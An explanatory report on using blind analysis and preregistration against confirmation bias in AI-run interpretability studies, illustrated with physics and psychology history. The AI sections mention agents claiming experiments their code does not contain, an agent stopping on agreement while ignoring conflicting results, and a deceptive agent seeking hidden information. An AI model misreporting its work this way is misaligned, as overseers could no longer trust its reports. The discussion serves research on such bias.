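# Blind analysis as a guard against confirmation bias in AI-run interpretability studies

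## What is an AI-run interpretability study, and where can expectation enter it?

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by what its internal parts compute. Developers write the procedure that trains a neural network, but what the network learns is stored in millions or billions of numerical weights that nobody set by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts to interpret such weights back to the 1980s. For most of the time since then, researchers did this work manually, looking at single neurons and reporting what seemed to activate them.

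An interpretability agent is an AI system that chooses, runs and interprets experiments on a model's internals. Some research groups build these agents specially, but Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, pointed out that general coding agents such as Claude Code will already look for a mechanism in a named model when asked. Tan called the field a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many claims by intervening on the model directly. He thought the bottleneck had moved from running the experiments to trusting the agents that run them.

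Agents also do a growing share of AI research in general. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its own figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, though it runs none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to Soni (2026) in the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was under 1% in February. "Leads" means that a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work, according to 杨 in the Chinese financial press report *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*.

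Confirmation bias means seeking, reading or reporting evidence in ways that favour a conclusion the analyst expects or wants. Human analysts can do this, and an AI analyst may too. Other sciences have developed two defences against it, blind analysis and preregistration. In a blind analysis, someone hides the result, or the data that would reveal it, until the analysts have fixed their method. In a preregistration, researchers record and date their hypotheses, planned analysis and decision rules before they see the results.

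### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

Most current interpretability work concerns language models. These models take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), pass it through a stack of layers and produce a probability for each possible next token. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. A component is any part that researchers can study on its own, such as an attention head or a learned feature. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task.

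A component's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given text. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one text, replaces one component's activations with those it produced on a different text, and sees how this affects the model's answer. If the answer changes, the component played a causal role in it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a mixture of many features, with only a few active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can name.

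Two quicker checks often come first. An attention pattern shows which earlier tokens a head draws on, or "attends to". The logit lens converts an intermediate activation directly into next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there.

### One cycle of an agent's work

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a standard worked example in interpretability. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early model that is tiny by today's standards, does this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 of the attention heads involved, in six groups.

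At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and mark the name as a repeat. Previous token heads and induction heads supply the same signal in two steps. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) use the signal to make later heads attend less to John. Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers make Mary a less likely output, perhaps as a hedge against overconfidence.

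Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain, one at a time, the attention heads in circuits that people had already mapped. The agent starts with 20 example prompts, along with attention patterns and logit lens readings for ten of them. In each round it reads the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses that could account for them, and proposes further experiments, giving a reason for each. Separate software runs the experiments and returns the results. The rounds continue until the agent submits a final hypothesis with a short summary of the evidence. Each head took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls.

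Haklay and colleagues printed extracts from one run, on head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the name movers. The agent first noted that at the final "to" the head gave 0.81 of its attention to Joseph when Gregory was the giver, and 0.87 to Ryan when Kenneth was. The logit lens often gave the attended name a probability above 0.9. The agent then proposed five hypotheses, including that the head picks out the recipient of a gift, that it retrieves whoever is not acting, whatever the verb, and that it merely follows a simple rule about where names appear in a sentence.

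To separate these, the agent wrote sentences that replaced giving with "talked to" and "looked at", sentences that changed the order of the names, and sentences with three people. It also planned a patching experiment with a prompt in which the head attends to somebody else. The write-up described a "human recipient identification" mechanism. Removing the head's contribution lowered the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16, and the head responded differently to companies than to people. This account is close to the published one, with some additions.

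### Where expectation can enter

The analysis path is the full set of choices that leads from data to a reported result. The run on head 9.9 contains many such choices.

Some expectations entered before the first experiment. The instructions asked for one unified hypothesis covering most of the prompts, which assumes that a head has one function. Haklay and colleagues also supplied only heads from known circuits, so the agent never examined a head with nothing to find. People usually make this kind of choice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people there still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A human expectation can therefore enter a study through its question, even if the agent is impartial afterwards.

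Expectation can also enter through the choice of prompts. Activation patching measures the effect of a difference between two texts, so whoever writes the second text decides what the experiment can detect. If the second text is the Mary and John sentence with Mary as the giver, the right answer becomes John, and the patch changes both the recipient's identity and the position of the recipient's name. If the second text replaces the names with Alice and Bob in the same order, only identity changes. A head that copies names and a head that signals "the first of the two" could give the same result in the first experiment. Only the second experiment would distinguish them, but an analyst who already believes in name movers may see no reason to run it.

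The choice of metric matters as much and is easier to overlook. Suppose that patching a head lowers the probability of "Mary", the correct answer, from 0.60 to 0.50 and that of "John" from 0.10 to 0.05. The model gives the correct answer a lower probability without the head's normal output, so by this metric the head was helping. Many researchers prefer the logit difference, which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It rises from ln 6, about 1.8, to ln 10, about 2.3, so by this metric the head was hurting. Both metrics are defensible, so an analyst who computes both before settling on one could choose which conclusion to report.

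Results are often mixed and need interpretation. The agent's instructions gave two possible explanations for a patch with no effect: the head has no influence on the answer, or the two texts happened to carry the same relevant information. Both are legitimate, but the second lets an analyst keep a favoured hypothesis after a failed test. The instructions did recommend trying further counterfactuals to decide between the two explanations. Labels can leave similar room for interpretation. Earlier work on another small model, Pythia-160M, had described head 2.6 as a previous token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 text samples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Nobody had set a threshold for how often this must happen for the label to apply.

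In the run on head 9.9, the agent reported two findings that are hard to reconcile. It reported that the logit lens showed the head promoting a particular name with a probability near 1, and that patching did not transfer specific names. If the head's output favors one name that strongly, patching it into another sentence should make the model somewhat more likely to predict that name, unless other heads outweigh it. The agent concluded that the head carries positional information without investigating this discrepancy.

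It could do so because its instructions were to finish once it thought its hypothesis was proved and no more experiments were needed. A rule like this lets the analyst decide when to stop. An analyst who keeps testing while the results disagree with a hypothesis, and stops as soon as they agree, will end on agreement more often than the evidence warrants, even if every experiment is sound.

The last step is choosing what to report. Agents give different answers on different runs and are easy to rerun. Haklay and colleagues produced fifteen groupings of the heads for each task and scored them by how similarly the heads within a group behaved when swapped for one another inside the model. On a task about acronyms, the human experts' grouping scored 0.16. The agent's groupings averaged −0.02, but the best scored 0.30. Haklay and colleagues reported both the average and the best score. If they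 had reported only the best run, the agent would have appeared to beat the experts.

### Error, bias and deception

Some wrong conclusions come from honest errors that have nothing to do with expectation. For example, an agent might miscount the tokens and patch head 9.9 at "drink" instead of "to". Confirmation bias enters if the agent rechecks its count when the head seems to do nothing but not when the head looks like a name mover, because it then corrects only the mistakes that stand in the way of the familiar answer. Deliberate deception would mean that the agent established one thing and knowingly wrote another. It can be hard to tell which of these happened from the write-up alone. Tan has seen agents claim experiments that their code does not contain, which might be carelessness or something worse.

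Blinding guards against confirmation bias because an analyst who cannot see whether a choice helps the expected answer cannot favour that answer. It does not correct the miscounted token and may not catch an invented experiment, and an agent intent on deceiving could look for the hidden information. Blinding does not depend on whether an AI system really expects or wants anything. For an agent, confirmation bias is a pattern in its choices, and researchers can test for it by giving the agent the same data with different expectations.

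Those expectations are of two kinds. The first is an expected conclusion, which the literature already supports. For head 9.9 it is "name mover", and the model behind the agent had that label available from the start. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit, without experiments or web access, it listed the groups of heads by number and put 9.9 among the name movers. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task. Memory, as well as the experiments, could therefore have contributed to the close match between the agent's account and the published one.

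A convenient conclusion is one that the developer or user hopes to hear. Nobody has much at stake in what head 9.9 does, but a company about to release a model would rather learn that a worrying component is harmless, and a user who asks why a model gave some answer may be hoping for reassurance. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes agents that would explain a model's diagnosis to a doctor and repair the faults that the doctor finds. He counts an explanation that leads people to trust a wrong answer as a failure, and would judge explanations by whether they help experts catch mistakes. Judging them by user satisfaction would reward convenient conclusions.

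The expected answer and the convenient answer can bias a study in opposite directions. A researcher who hopes for a striking paper would find it convenient to overturn the published account of the IOI circuit, however firmly the literature supports it. Guarding against each bias also requires hiding different information. To keep an agent from relying on the expected answer, someone has to disguise the task, the model or the head so that the agent cannot connect them with what it has read. The agent can know the task without favoring a convenient answer, provided that it cannot tell which of two models its developer wants to release.

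## Why and how do physicists hide their results from themselves?

Particle physicists began to hide their own results as a regular practice around 1990. They worried mainly that an analyst who knows what earlier experiments found, or what theory predicts, may keep adjusting a measurement until it agrees. Drug trials had long kept doctors and patients from knowing who received the real treatment, but most physicists could still see the current value of their answer while they worked.

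### Evidence that expectations shifted past results

Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, began with four measurements of the speed of light, made between 1930 and 1940, that were about 17 km/s too low. The error is only 0.006%, but Oser (2010), in *Blind Analyses*, pointed out that several of the values missed the true one by several times their stated uncertainty. The experiments used different techniques, so a shared instrument fault is a less natural explanation. Raymond Birge, who reviewed the experiments in 1957, suspected that investigators look for mistakes only until their result is near the accepted value.

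Klein and Roodman then examined four quantities from particle physics: the lifetimes of the neutron and of the short-lived kaon, the mass of the lambda particle, and a ratio that describes how neutrons decay. For each measurement, they looked up the average published at the time. If expectations had no influence, measurements should scatter around the true value, best estimated by the modern average, but they should sit closer to the older average if physicists were drawn to the accepted answer.

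They compared the measurements with the earlier and final averages using chi-squared, a measure of misfit. It takes each measurement's distance from a reference value, divides it by the stated uncertainty, squares it and adds up the results. If the reference and the uncertainties are both right, the total should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which here is roughly the number of measurements. The total was 131.2 for 83 degrees of freedom around the earlier averages, and 249.7 for about 82 around the final ones. Neither fit is good, since chance alone would seldom give more than 110, but the measurements are clearly closer to the earlier averages, which the experimenters could have read beforehand.

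Klein and Roodman described this evidence of bias as circumstantial. They had picked the four quantities themselves and called their own selection biased. Laboratories often share techniques, so one overlooked flaw could shift a whole generation of results in the same direction. An unknown physical correction could do the same.

A larger study, *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), found similar evidence. It analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and found that physics results published close together in time agree better than results published further apart. Medical results showed no such pattern. The study also included exercises in which several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected value or one another's results. Pairs of these measurements disagreed by more than five times their combined uncertainty 12% of the time, compared with 2.4% in particle physics.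 The particle physicists' results may have agreed more closely because they knew the expected value. The laboratories' skill probably matters too, because the figure was only 6.2% in a subset of comparisons between national standards institutes.

Published results can also agree suspiciously well. Roodman (2003), in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, found that published values for the ratio of two B meson lifetimes had a chi-squared of 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom. Measurements with accurate uncertainties would agree that closely only 1.5% of the time.

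In one case, a result changed after physicists blinded their analysis. In the early 1980s William Fairbank's group levitated small niobium spheres and reported charges of −0.343 and +0.328, in units of the electron's charge. These were close to the one-third charges that free quarks could carry, but other groups could not find free quarks. At a colleague's suggestion, Fairbank's group added an unknown random number to the data and removed it only after finishing the calculations. According to Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, the charges then came out at +0.189 and +0.253, which matched no major theory. Jeng says the group reanalysed its original data, in which case the change must have come from the calculations, but Oser says it took new data, which makes other explanations more plausible.

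The argument for blinding holds even if nobody can prove bias in any of these cases. Physicists normally estimate the size of a source of error and include it in the stated uncertainty. Klein and Roodman argued that nobody can estimate the size of an analyst's own bias, so the only remedy is to keep it from affecting the result.

### How bias gets into a measurement

Klein and Roodman described three ways bias can enter an analysis. The first is the tuning of cuts. A particle physics experiment records many events, usually collisions or decays, and a cut is a rule for discarding some of them, such as those with too little energy. Often a range of cut values would serve equally well, but the result varies slightly within that range because each value admits a slightly different set of events. An analyst who can see the result may settle on a value that moves it in the direction they favor.

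Small preferences of this kind add up. Suppose there are *m* cuts, each of which should accept a fraction *A* of the background events in the region where a signal might appear, but in fact accepts a slightly larger fraction *A′*. Starting from *N* events, the false signal has a significance of

S = [(A′/A)^m − 1] × √(N × A^m)

Klein and Roodman consider 2,500 events and ten cuts, each of which should keep 90% of the events that reach it. The cuts should leave 2,500 × 0.9^10, or about 872 events, with a chance variation of about the square root of that count, 30. If each cut lets through 1% too many events, the excess compounds to 1.01^10 − 1, or 10.5%. That is 91 extra events, about three times the chance variation. Physicists would call this a 3-sigma signal, and chance alone would produce an excess this large in about one or two of every thousand experiments.

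They conceded that a 1% bias per cut is hard to reach, because the analyst would have to tune aggressively or start with a lucky excess. Oser simulated a milder case, in which an imaginary student also has 2,500 events and ten cuts. The student's simulations indicate a value near 0.90 for each cut but cannot distinguish 0.88 from 0.92, so the student picks whichever value in that range gives the strongest signal. Oser ran this procedure on 1,000 artificial data sets that contained only background. The average false signal was only 1.1 sigma, but the share of data sets with a 3-sigma signal rose from 0.2% to 4.5%, even though a reviewer would have accepted every cut.

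The second route is to accept or reject events one at a time. This matters most in searches for rare processes, where a handful of events decides the outcome. Almost any event looks odd in some respect if a physicist studies it closely enough, and that oddity can justify discarding it. Removing events produces a stricter limit than the data justify, while keeping them can produce a false discovery. Physicists can also discard whole batches of data in this way. Oser recounted how physicists in the 1960s reported that the signal of a particle called the A2 had two peaks instead of one. They had been discarding runs in which the split did not appear, and their detector was so complex that they could always find something wrong with those runs.

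The third route is the decision to stop, which Klein and Roodman thought was probably the most common. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, expected a value of 1, and got 1.02 with an uncertainty of 0.10. The correct value is about 2. Their apparatus had problems with stray magnetic fields and poor alignment, and according to Oser, they believed they had these under control once the result agreed with the theory. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. According to Jeng, Barnett repeated the work after hearing of Einstein's result and then reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. The interpretability agent that studied head 9.9 could also stop once it thought its hypothesis was proved.

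### Hiding a number

The simplest protection is to withhold one number needed for the final calculation. Frank Dunnington did this in 1932 when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The formula included the angle between the electron source and the detector, which had to be close to 340 degrees. Dunnington asked his machinist to build the apparatus with an angle near, but not exactly, that value. He then did the whole analysis without knowing the exact angle, and measured it only when he was ready to publish. He warned readers how easy it is to "unconsciously work toward a certain value".

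Blinding is more secure when someone outside the experiment holds the hidden value. In 1985 a group at the University of California, Irvine, tested Newton's law of gravity by measuring the pull of several masses on a delicate balance. The group knew one of the masses, a 43-gram piece, only to within 1%. Someone outside the collaboration knew its exact mass and withheld it until the analysis was complete.

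Most modern experiments are too complex for this, because physicists need accurate values for the parts of the detector in order to calibrate it. They can instead add a hidden offset to the result. KTeV, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, introduced the method in the 1990s to measure a quantity called ε′/ε, which describes a slight difference between matter and antimatter in the decays of kaons. Two previous experiments had disagreed about it by roughly 2.5 sigma, and theorists' predictions ranged from a few ten-thousandths to about fifteen. Anyone who saw the running answer would have known which camp it favoured. KTeV therefore programmed its software to display

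ε′/ε (hidden) = s × ε′/ε + C

where *s* was either +1 or −1 and *C* was a random constant. The computer chose both and showed neither. It drew *C* from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 60 ten-thousandths, wide enough to cover all the earlier results and predictions.

Suppose the true value is 20 ten-thousandths, *s* is −1 and *C* is −35. The screen shows −55. If a better calibration raises the true value to 22, the screen shows −57. The analysts can see how much the calibration changed the result, but not whether it moved it up or down. If only *C* were hidden, they would know the direction of every change and could favour changes in one direction, even without knowing the starting value.

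The method suited KTeV because the physicists could do almost all their work without knowing the final number. They could compare their simulations with the data for each type of decay separately, and gave up only the comparison that combined the decay types into ε′/ε. However, they had to reveal the sign early to complete their study of the uncertainties. They removed the offset a week before announcing the result.

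A computer program can also act as the key holder. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes an experiment in Japan that measures the microwave frequency at which a short-lived atom changes state. A program generates a random offset of up to 8 kHz, encrypts it with a password, adds it to whatever frequency the operator enters, and hides the signal generator's display. The physicists chose this range because the offset has to be larger than the precision they are aiming for but small enough not to affect the strength of the microwaves.

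#### When a graph gives the answer away

Hiding the result behind an offset doesn't help if physicists can see the answer elsewhere. BaBar, an experiment in California, compared when B mesons and their antimatter counterparts decay. The difference between the two sets of decay times gives a quantity called sin2β, which other measurements suggested was about 0.7. The physicists could hide the fitted number as KTeV did, but they also had to check the fit against graphs of the decay times. Anyone who saw the two curves side by side could estimate sin2β.

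BaBar therefore plotted a disguised time,

Δt (hidden) = s × tag × Δt + offset

where *s* is again a hidden sign, and the tag is +1 for a B meson and −1 for its counterpart. The two curves are nearly mirror images, so reversing one of them lays it almost exactly over the other. Each curve is also lopsided around time zero, and the offset conceals this by hiding where zero is. The fit itself used the true times. The physicists also agreed not to draw the fitted curve over the data, because the smooth line would have revealed what the scattered points did not. They plotted only the gaps between the curve and the points. By the third published result they had found a simpler solution, which was to plot both kinds of particle together, so that the difference cancelled out.

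#### Dividing the answer between groups

Physicists can also split the analysis so that no group can calculate the result alone. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, behaves like a small magnet, and theory predicts its strength very precisely. The Muon g−2 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that strength from two frequencies, one for how the muons' magnetic direction turns and one for the surrounding magnetic field. A separate group analysed each frequency and added its own hidden offset, so the groups could discuss their work without revealing the true values. They combined the two numbers only when both groups had finished.

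The successor experiment at Fermilab used several layers of blinding. Fermilab physicists from outside the collaboration set and monitored the clock that timed the detector signals (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*). The clock nominally ran at 40 MHz, but its real rate was a secret value between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026, *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*). That range is about 400 times as wide as the uncertainty of the final result. Five teams then analysed the data, each with its own additional software offset, which kept them from steering towards one another's results.

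After the teams had finished and others had reviewed their work, they all switched to one common offset, still unknown, so they could compare answers without learning the true one. They found minor problems in two of the seven analyses that went into the final average, and fixing them changed the results by a few parts per billion. The collaboration then froze every part of the calculation before learning the true rate of the clock.

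### Hiding part of the data

An offset does not help when the result is a count, such as the number of times a rare decay occurred. For these searches, physicists hide the signal region, the part of the data where the effect would appear. Experiment E791 at Brookhaven was the first to do this. It looked for a long-lived kaon decaying into a muon and an electron, which should not happen according to the standard theory of particle physics.

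For each candidate event, the physicists calculated the combined mass of the two particles and their sideways momentum. In a real decay, the combined mass would be the kaon's mass, about 498 MeV, and there would be almost no sideways momentum. They drew a box around those values and did not look inside. They chose their cuts using events outside the box and estimated how many background events would fall inside it. Then they opened the box and found it empty, so they could set an upper limit on how often the decay occurs.

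The method requires physicists to know in advance where the signal would appear and to be able to estimate the background there without looking, usually by extrapolating from neighbouring events. Klein and Roodman recommended it for nearly all rare-decay searches, since these usually meet both conditions. They also advised making the hidden region somewhat larger than necessary, so that the analysts can still adjust the final boundaries while blind. If the analysts need to study the signal events to check whether the detector works properly, they have to hide something else.

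#### Adding and removing events

The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada counted neutrons that neutrinos from the Sun knocked loose in a tank of heavy water. The physicists had already published one measurement and wanted the second to be independent of it. They could not hide the neutron data from themselves and still check it properly, so they altered the count instead.

Muons from cosmic rays also knock loose neutrons that look nearly identical to the ones the observatory was built to detect. Normally the analysis discarded everything within 20 seconds after a muon. For the blind analysis, the software left a small gap in this exclusion period, close to the 5 milliseconds that a neutron typically takes to be captured. The gap let in a number of muon-produced neutrons comparable to the number of neutrons expected from the Sun. Nobody in the collaboration knew the gap's position or width,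 so they couldn't tell how many false events the data contained.

Adding events was not enough, because the true count could then only be lower than the visible one. If the visible count already looked too low, the analysts would have had a reason to search for lost neutrons rather than for extra background. The software therefore also removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%, so the analysts could not tell whether the true count was higher or lower than the visible one. Shortly before publication, the collaboration restored the data and repeated the fits. The result was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, in good agreement with the earlier 5.09 million.

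This approach needs false events that nobody can tell from real ones. Computer simulations are often not realistic enough, so the observatory used real neutrons from another source.

#### Working on a fraction

A more general method is to develop the analysis on a small part of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest. A cut that favoured the signal by chance in the first part will have almost no tendency to favour it in the second, unless the signal is real. Klein and Roodman gave the example of MiniBooNE, a neutrino experiment that opened only 0.5% of its data and also hid its signal region.

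The open part has to be a fair sample of the whole, which takes care if the detector or the beam changes over time, and large enough to reveal the background. If it exceeds about 30% of the data, Klein and Roodman would leave it out of the final result, because any tuning would carry over into it. Oser described a group that believed it had found a new particle in collisions between heavy atoms, until it divided a new data set this way and the particle appeared in the open part but not in the rest.

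Dividing the data protects only against tuning the method to chance fluctuations. The analysts still see the result when they apply the method to the remaining data, and can then decide that something needs fixing.

### LIGO's false discovery

These methods all keep analysts from knowing the result. LIGO, which operates gravitational wave detectors in Washington state and Louisiana, instead let its analysts see a result but kept them from knowing whether it was real. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space produced by events such as the merger of two black holes. In 2009 nobody had detected one directly. LIGO and its European partner Virgo allowed a team of about five people to plant fake signals in the detectors by nudging the mirrors with magnetic fields.

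The analysts knew that there might be one such signal, several or none. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *Blind Injection* (2007) described an earlier version of the scheme, in which a random process decided the number of injections, with a 37% chance of none. The LIGO director held the details, and the injection team's actions left a trace in data channels that everyone else had promised not to open.

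In Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein describe the night of 16 September 2010, when Kanner, then a graduate student, was on call. An automatic alert woke him at 2:40 a.m. The plots showed a strong signal with a rising pitch, or "chirp", as theorists expected from two merging black holes. Nine people in the United States and Italy discussed it by phone for half an hour, then had robotic telescopes search the part of the sky it seemed to come from. They nicknamed the signal the Big Dog, after the constellation there, Canis Major.

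The analysis took six months. The analysts mainly had to find out how often noise alone could produce a match between the two detectors. They shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's, so that any remaining match had to be a coincidence. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011), the first 100 shifts produced nothing as strong as the candidate, which showed only that such a coincidence happens less than once in 23 years. The analysts then shifted four months of data by every possible multiple of five seconds, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of observation. They found five matches at least as strong as the candidate, or one in 40,000 years. Because the search covered six categories of event, they reported a rate of one in 7,000 years.

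They also looked for more ordinary causes. Seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other sensors at the sites had recorded nothing that could explain the signal. The Louisiana detector had produced a loud burst of noise nine seconds earlier, but the signal lasted less than four seconds, so the two did not overlap.

Meanwhile, the collaborations wrote a discovery paper. Hundreds of people argued over whether its title should claim a discovery, a detection or only evidence, and they compromised on "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves". A separate committee checked the work. On 14 March 2011, about 300 members in Arcadia, California, and another 100 on video voted unanimously to announce the result. Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, then opened an envelope he had carried for more than six months and told them that the signal was a fake.

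The envelope also showed that the injected signal represented a black hole and a neutron star, not two black holes, and that its source was nowhere near Canis Major. *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* traced both discrepancies to the injection team, which had used outdated software with a sign error. Once the analysts allowed for these mistakes, their methods recovered the right values.

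#### Why a possible fake restrained both sides

Kanner and Weinstein described two opposite temptations among their colleagues. Some doubted that the detectors were sensitive enough to pick up a gravitational wave and were inclined to look only for reasons to dismiss the signal. Others badly wanted a discovery that might bring a Nobel Prize and were inclined to look only for reasons to believe in it. Because the injection team might have planted the signal, those hoping for a discovery had a strong motive to be careful, since they could be building a case for a fake. The doubters could no longer dismiss the signal just because they thought the detectors were too weak to pick up a real wave. The injection team could have made a fake strong enough to detect, and anyone who dismissed it would have failed the test.

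The scheme also tempted analysts to assume that a signal was planted. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, joked that an analyst could do so and get some sleep. LIGO therefore required everyone to treat the data as real. The evidence that these measures reduced bias is the participants' own testimony, since no second group analysed the same signal knowing it was genuine.

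A more measurable use of injected signals is to show what an analysis misses. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports on an injection in an earlier run. The ground near the Louisiana detector was shaking at the time, and a routine data-quality check excluded the signal. The analysts thought they would probably have pursued it anyway, but the exercise showed that a routine check could remove the kind of signal they were looking for.

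LIGO detected a real gravitational wave in September 2015, during a test period without blind injections. The physicists checked the secret channels for an injection anyway and found none. They then worked through the checklist from 2010.

### What blinding costs

Blinding slows some work down, and certain checks have to wait until after unblinding. Klein and Roodman thought most of the delay came from analysts checking their work more carefully before they looked at the result, which is partly the purpose of blinding. Oser recommended that analysts list every check they would make if the answer came out absurd, and do all of them while still blind. He had also heard colleagues ask how they would know they had the right answer if they could not see it, a question he said tends to end the debate in favour of blinding.

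A more serious danger is that analysts who are not allowed to look at the signal will miss something obvious. The physicist Burton Richter told Klein and Roodman about a search for a rare decay of the pion. A previous experiment had reported that it happened less than once in a million decays, so Richter's group put all its effort into reducing the background. Then they heard that physicists at CERN, the European laboratory, had seen it about once in 10,000 decays. Richter changed a setting to look at the signal directly and saw the decay, which the group could have seen on the first day. Klein and Roodman accepted that hiding the signal region carries the same risk, but noted that the group could have found so large an effect by looking at a small sample of the data in full.

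Searches for unknown particles are harder to blind. A new particle usually appears as a bump in a graph of masses, but nobody knows its mass beforehand, so there is no obvious region to hide. These searches also need blinding more than most, because the analyst has many places to look and chance will eventually produce a bump in one of them. Klein and Roodman thought dividing the data was the only standard method that could readily be used. Roodman had earlier suggested that analysts could also fix their cuts in advance if they had an independent estimate of the background.

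None of the methods works when people select events by inspecting them one at a time, because the inspection itself reveals the result. Blinding also does not correct a faulty instrument or a wrong assumption. Some physicists have proposed having several groups analyse the same data instead. This is a good way to find mistakes, but, as Oser objected, the second group may consider itself finished once its answer matches the first group's.

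### Changing the analysis after unblinding

In 2003 LIGO ran a strictly blind search for short bursts of gravitational waves. The analysts fixed their methods and threshold in advance. When they opened the data, one event had passed every test. Weinstein recalled that they soon identified it as the noise of a propeller plane, which the microphones had clearly recorded. Nobody had prepared a filter for private planes because they were not allowed over the Washington site, but a lost pilot had flown over it.

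A "religious war" followed. Purists wanted to keep the event in the calculation because the rules had not excluded it. Others, including the people who had built the detectors, thought it absurd to count an aeroplane as a possible gravitational wave. Weinstein concluded that strict blinding can be dangerous when physicists do not yet understand their instrument well enough to foresee its faults.

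Klein and Roodman took a middle position, in which analysts may correct an error they discover after unblinding and need not publish a result they know to be wrong. They should say in the publication which changes they made after unblinding. Ideally they decide in advance how to handle the likely cases, such as a hidden region that turns out to contain obvious background because someone forgot a cut. In that case they can either keep those events and accept a weaker limit, or apply the missing cut and work out how the late change affects the statistics. They may not adjust a cut to remove one particular event.

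Oser added that the analysts should publish the original blind answer next to the corrected one, explain why they think the original was wrong, and stop describing the final result as blind. The Irvine gravity group had done something similar in 1985, when it published both the result it had at unblinding and its later improvements to the analysis.

As a further safeguard, Klein and Roodman suggested that analysts should not decide alone when to unblind. At BaBar, where many members were at first wary of blinding, a wider group or a review committee had to be satisfied with an analysis before anyone saw the result.

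The Fermilab muon experiment shows how physicists can make a late correction credible. While working on their last data set, Aguillard and colleagues discovered that particles striking a detector briefly weakened its response to the next ones, which shifted the measured frequency by 21 to 46 parts per billion. They corrected the new data before unblinding, and they also corrected the collaboration's two earlier results, which were already public, and reported the size of each change. To justify the correction, they fired lasers at one of the detector stations and measured the effect directly, a test that did not depend on the muon result.

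## How did psychology take up blinding and preregistration, and do they reduce bias?

Physicists blind their analyses because an analyst can steer a calculation toward the result they expect. In psychology, the people and animals being studied can also respond to what an experimenter expects, and concern about this grew in the 1960s. Concern about bias in the analysis came mostly after 2010 and led psychologists first to preregistration and then to a version of the physicists' blinding.

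### Rosenthal's rats

In 1963 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and his student Kermit Fode published an experiment with twelve psychology students and 60 rats. Each student trained five rats to find the darker arm of a T-shaped maze. Rosenthal and Fode told half of the students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other half that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. All the rats actually came from the same ordinary stock, and the labels were random.

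Over five days, the "maze-bright" rats averaged 2.32 correct runs a day and the "maze-dull" rats 1.54. By the last day, the gap had grown to 3.26 against 1.83. The "dull" rats also refused to leave the start in 29% of runs, compared with 11% for the "bright" rats. Students with "bright" rats said they found them more pleasant and handled them more gently, so these rats may really have learned more. But the students also kept the scores, so some of the gap could have come from generous counting. Each student's rats all had the same label, so the effective sample was only the twelve students.

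Rosenthal and Fode reported a similar effect with people. Volunteers looked at photographs of faces and rated how successful each person seemed, from −10 to +10. Experimenters who expected an average of +5 obtained higher ratings than those who expected −5, although they all read out the same instructions.

Other psychologists had trouble repeating this. In 1968 Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver reviewed 31 studies of experimenter expectation and judged that 19 had not clearly shown an effect. A year later Barber and colleagues published five failed attempts to replicate it. Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, had three groups run the photograph experiment under two conditions, with different information about the results to expect, and found no difference that expectation could explain.

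Rosenthal and Donald Rubin answered the critics in 1978 by pooling 345 studies. About a third found a statistically significant effect, when chance alone should produce about one in twenty. The typical effect was large, about 0.7 standard deviations, but it varied from less than 0.2 in studies of reaction times and laboratory interviews to about 1.7 in studies of animal learning. Researchers may have left studies that found no effect unpublished, which would inflate these averages. The effect is probably real in some settings, but there is no single reliable figure for its size.

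In the rat experiment, the remedy would have been to hide the labels from the students. Blinding the analysis afterwards would not have helped, because the students had already run the rats and done the counting.

### Recording the plan in advance

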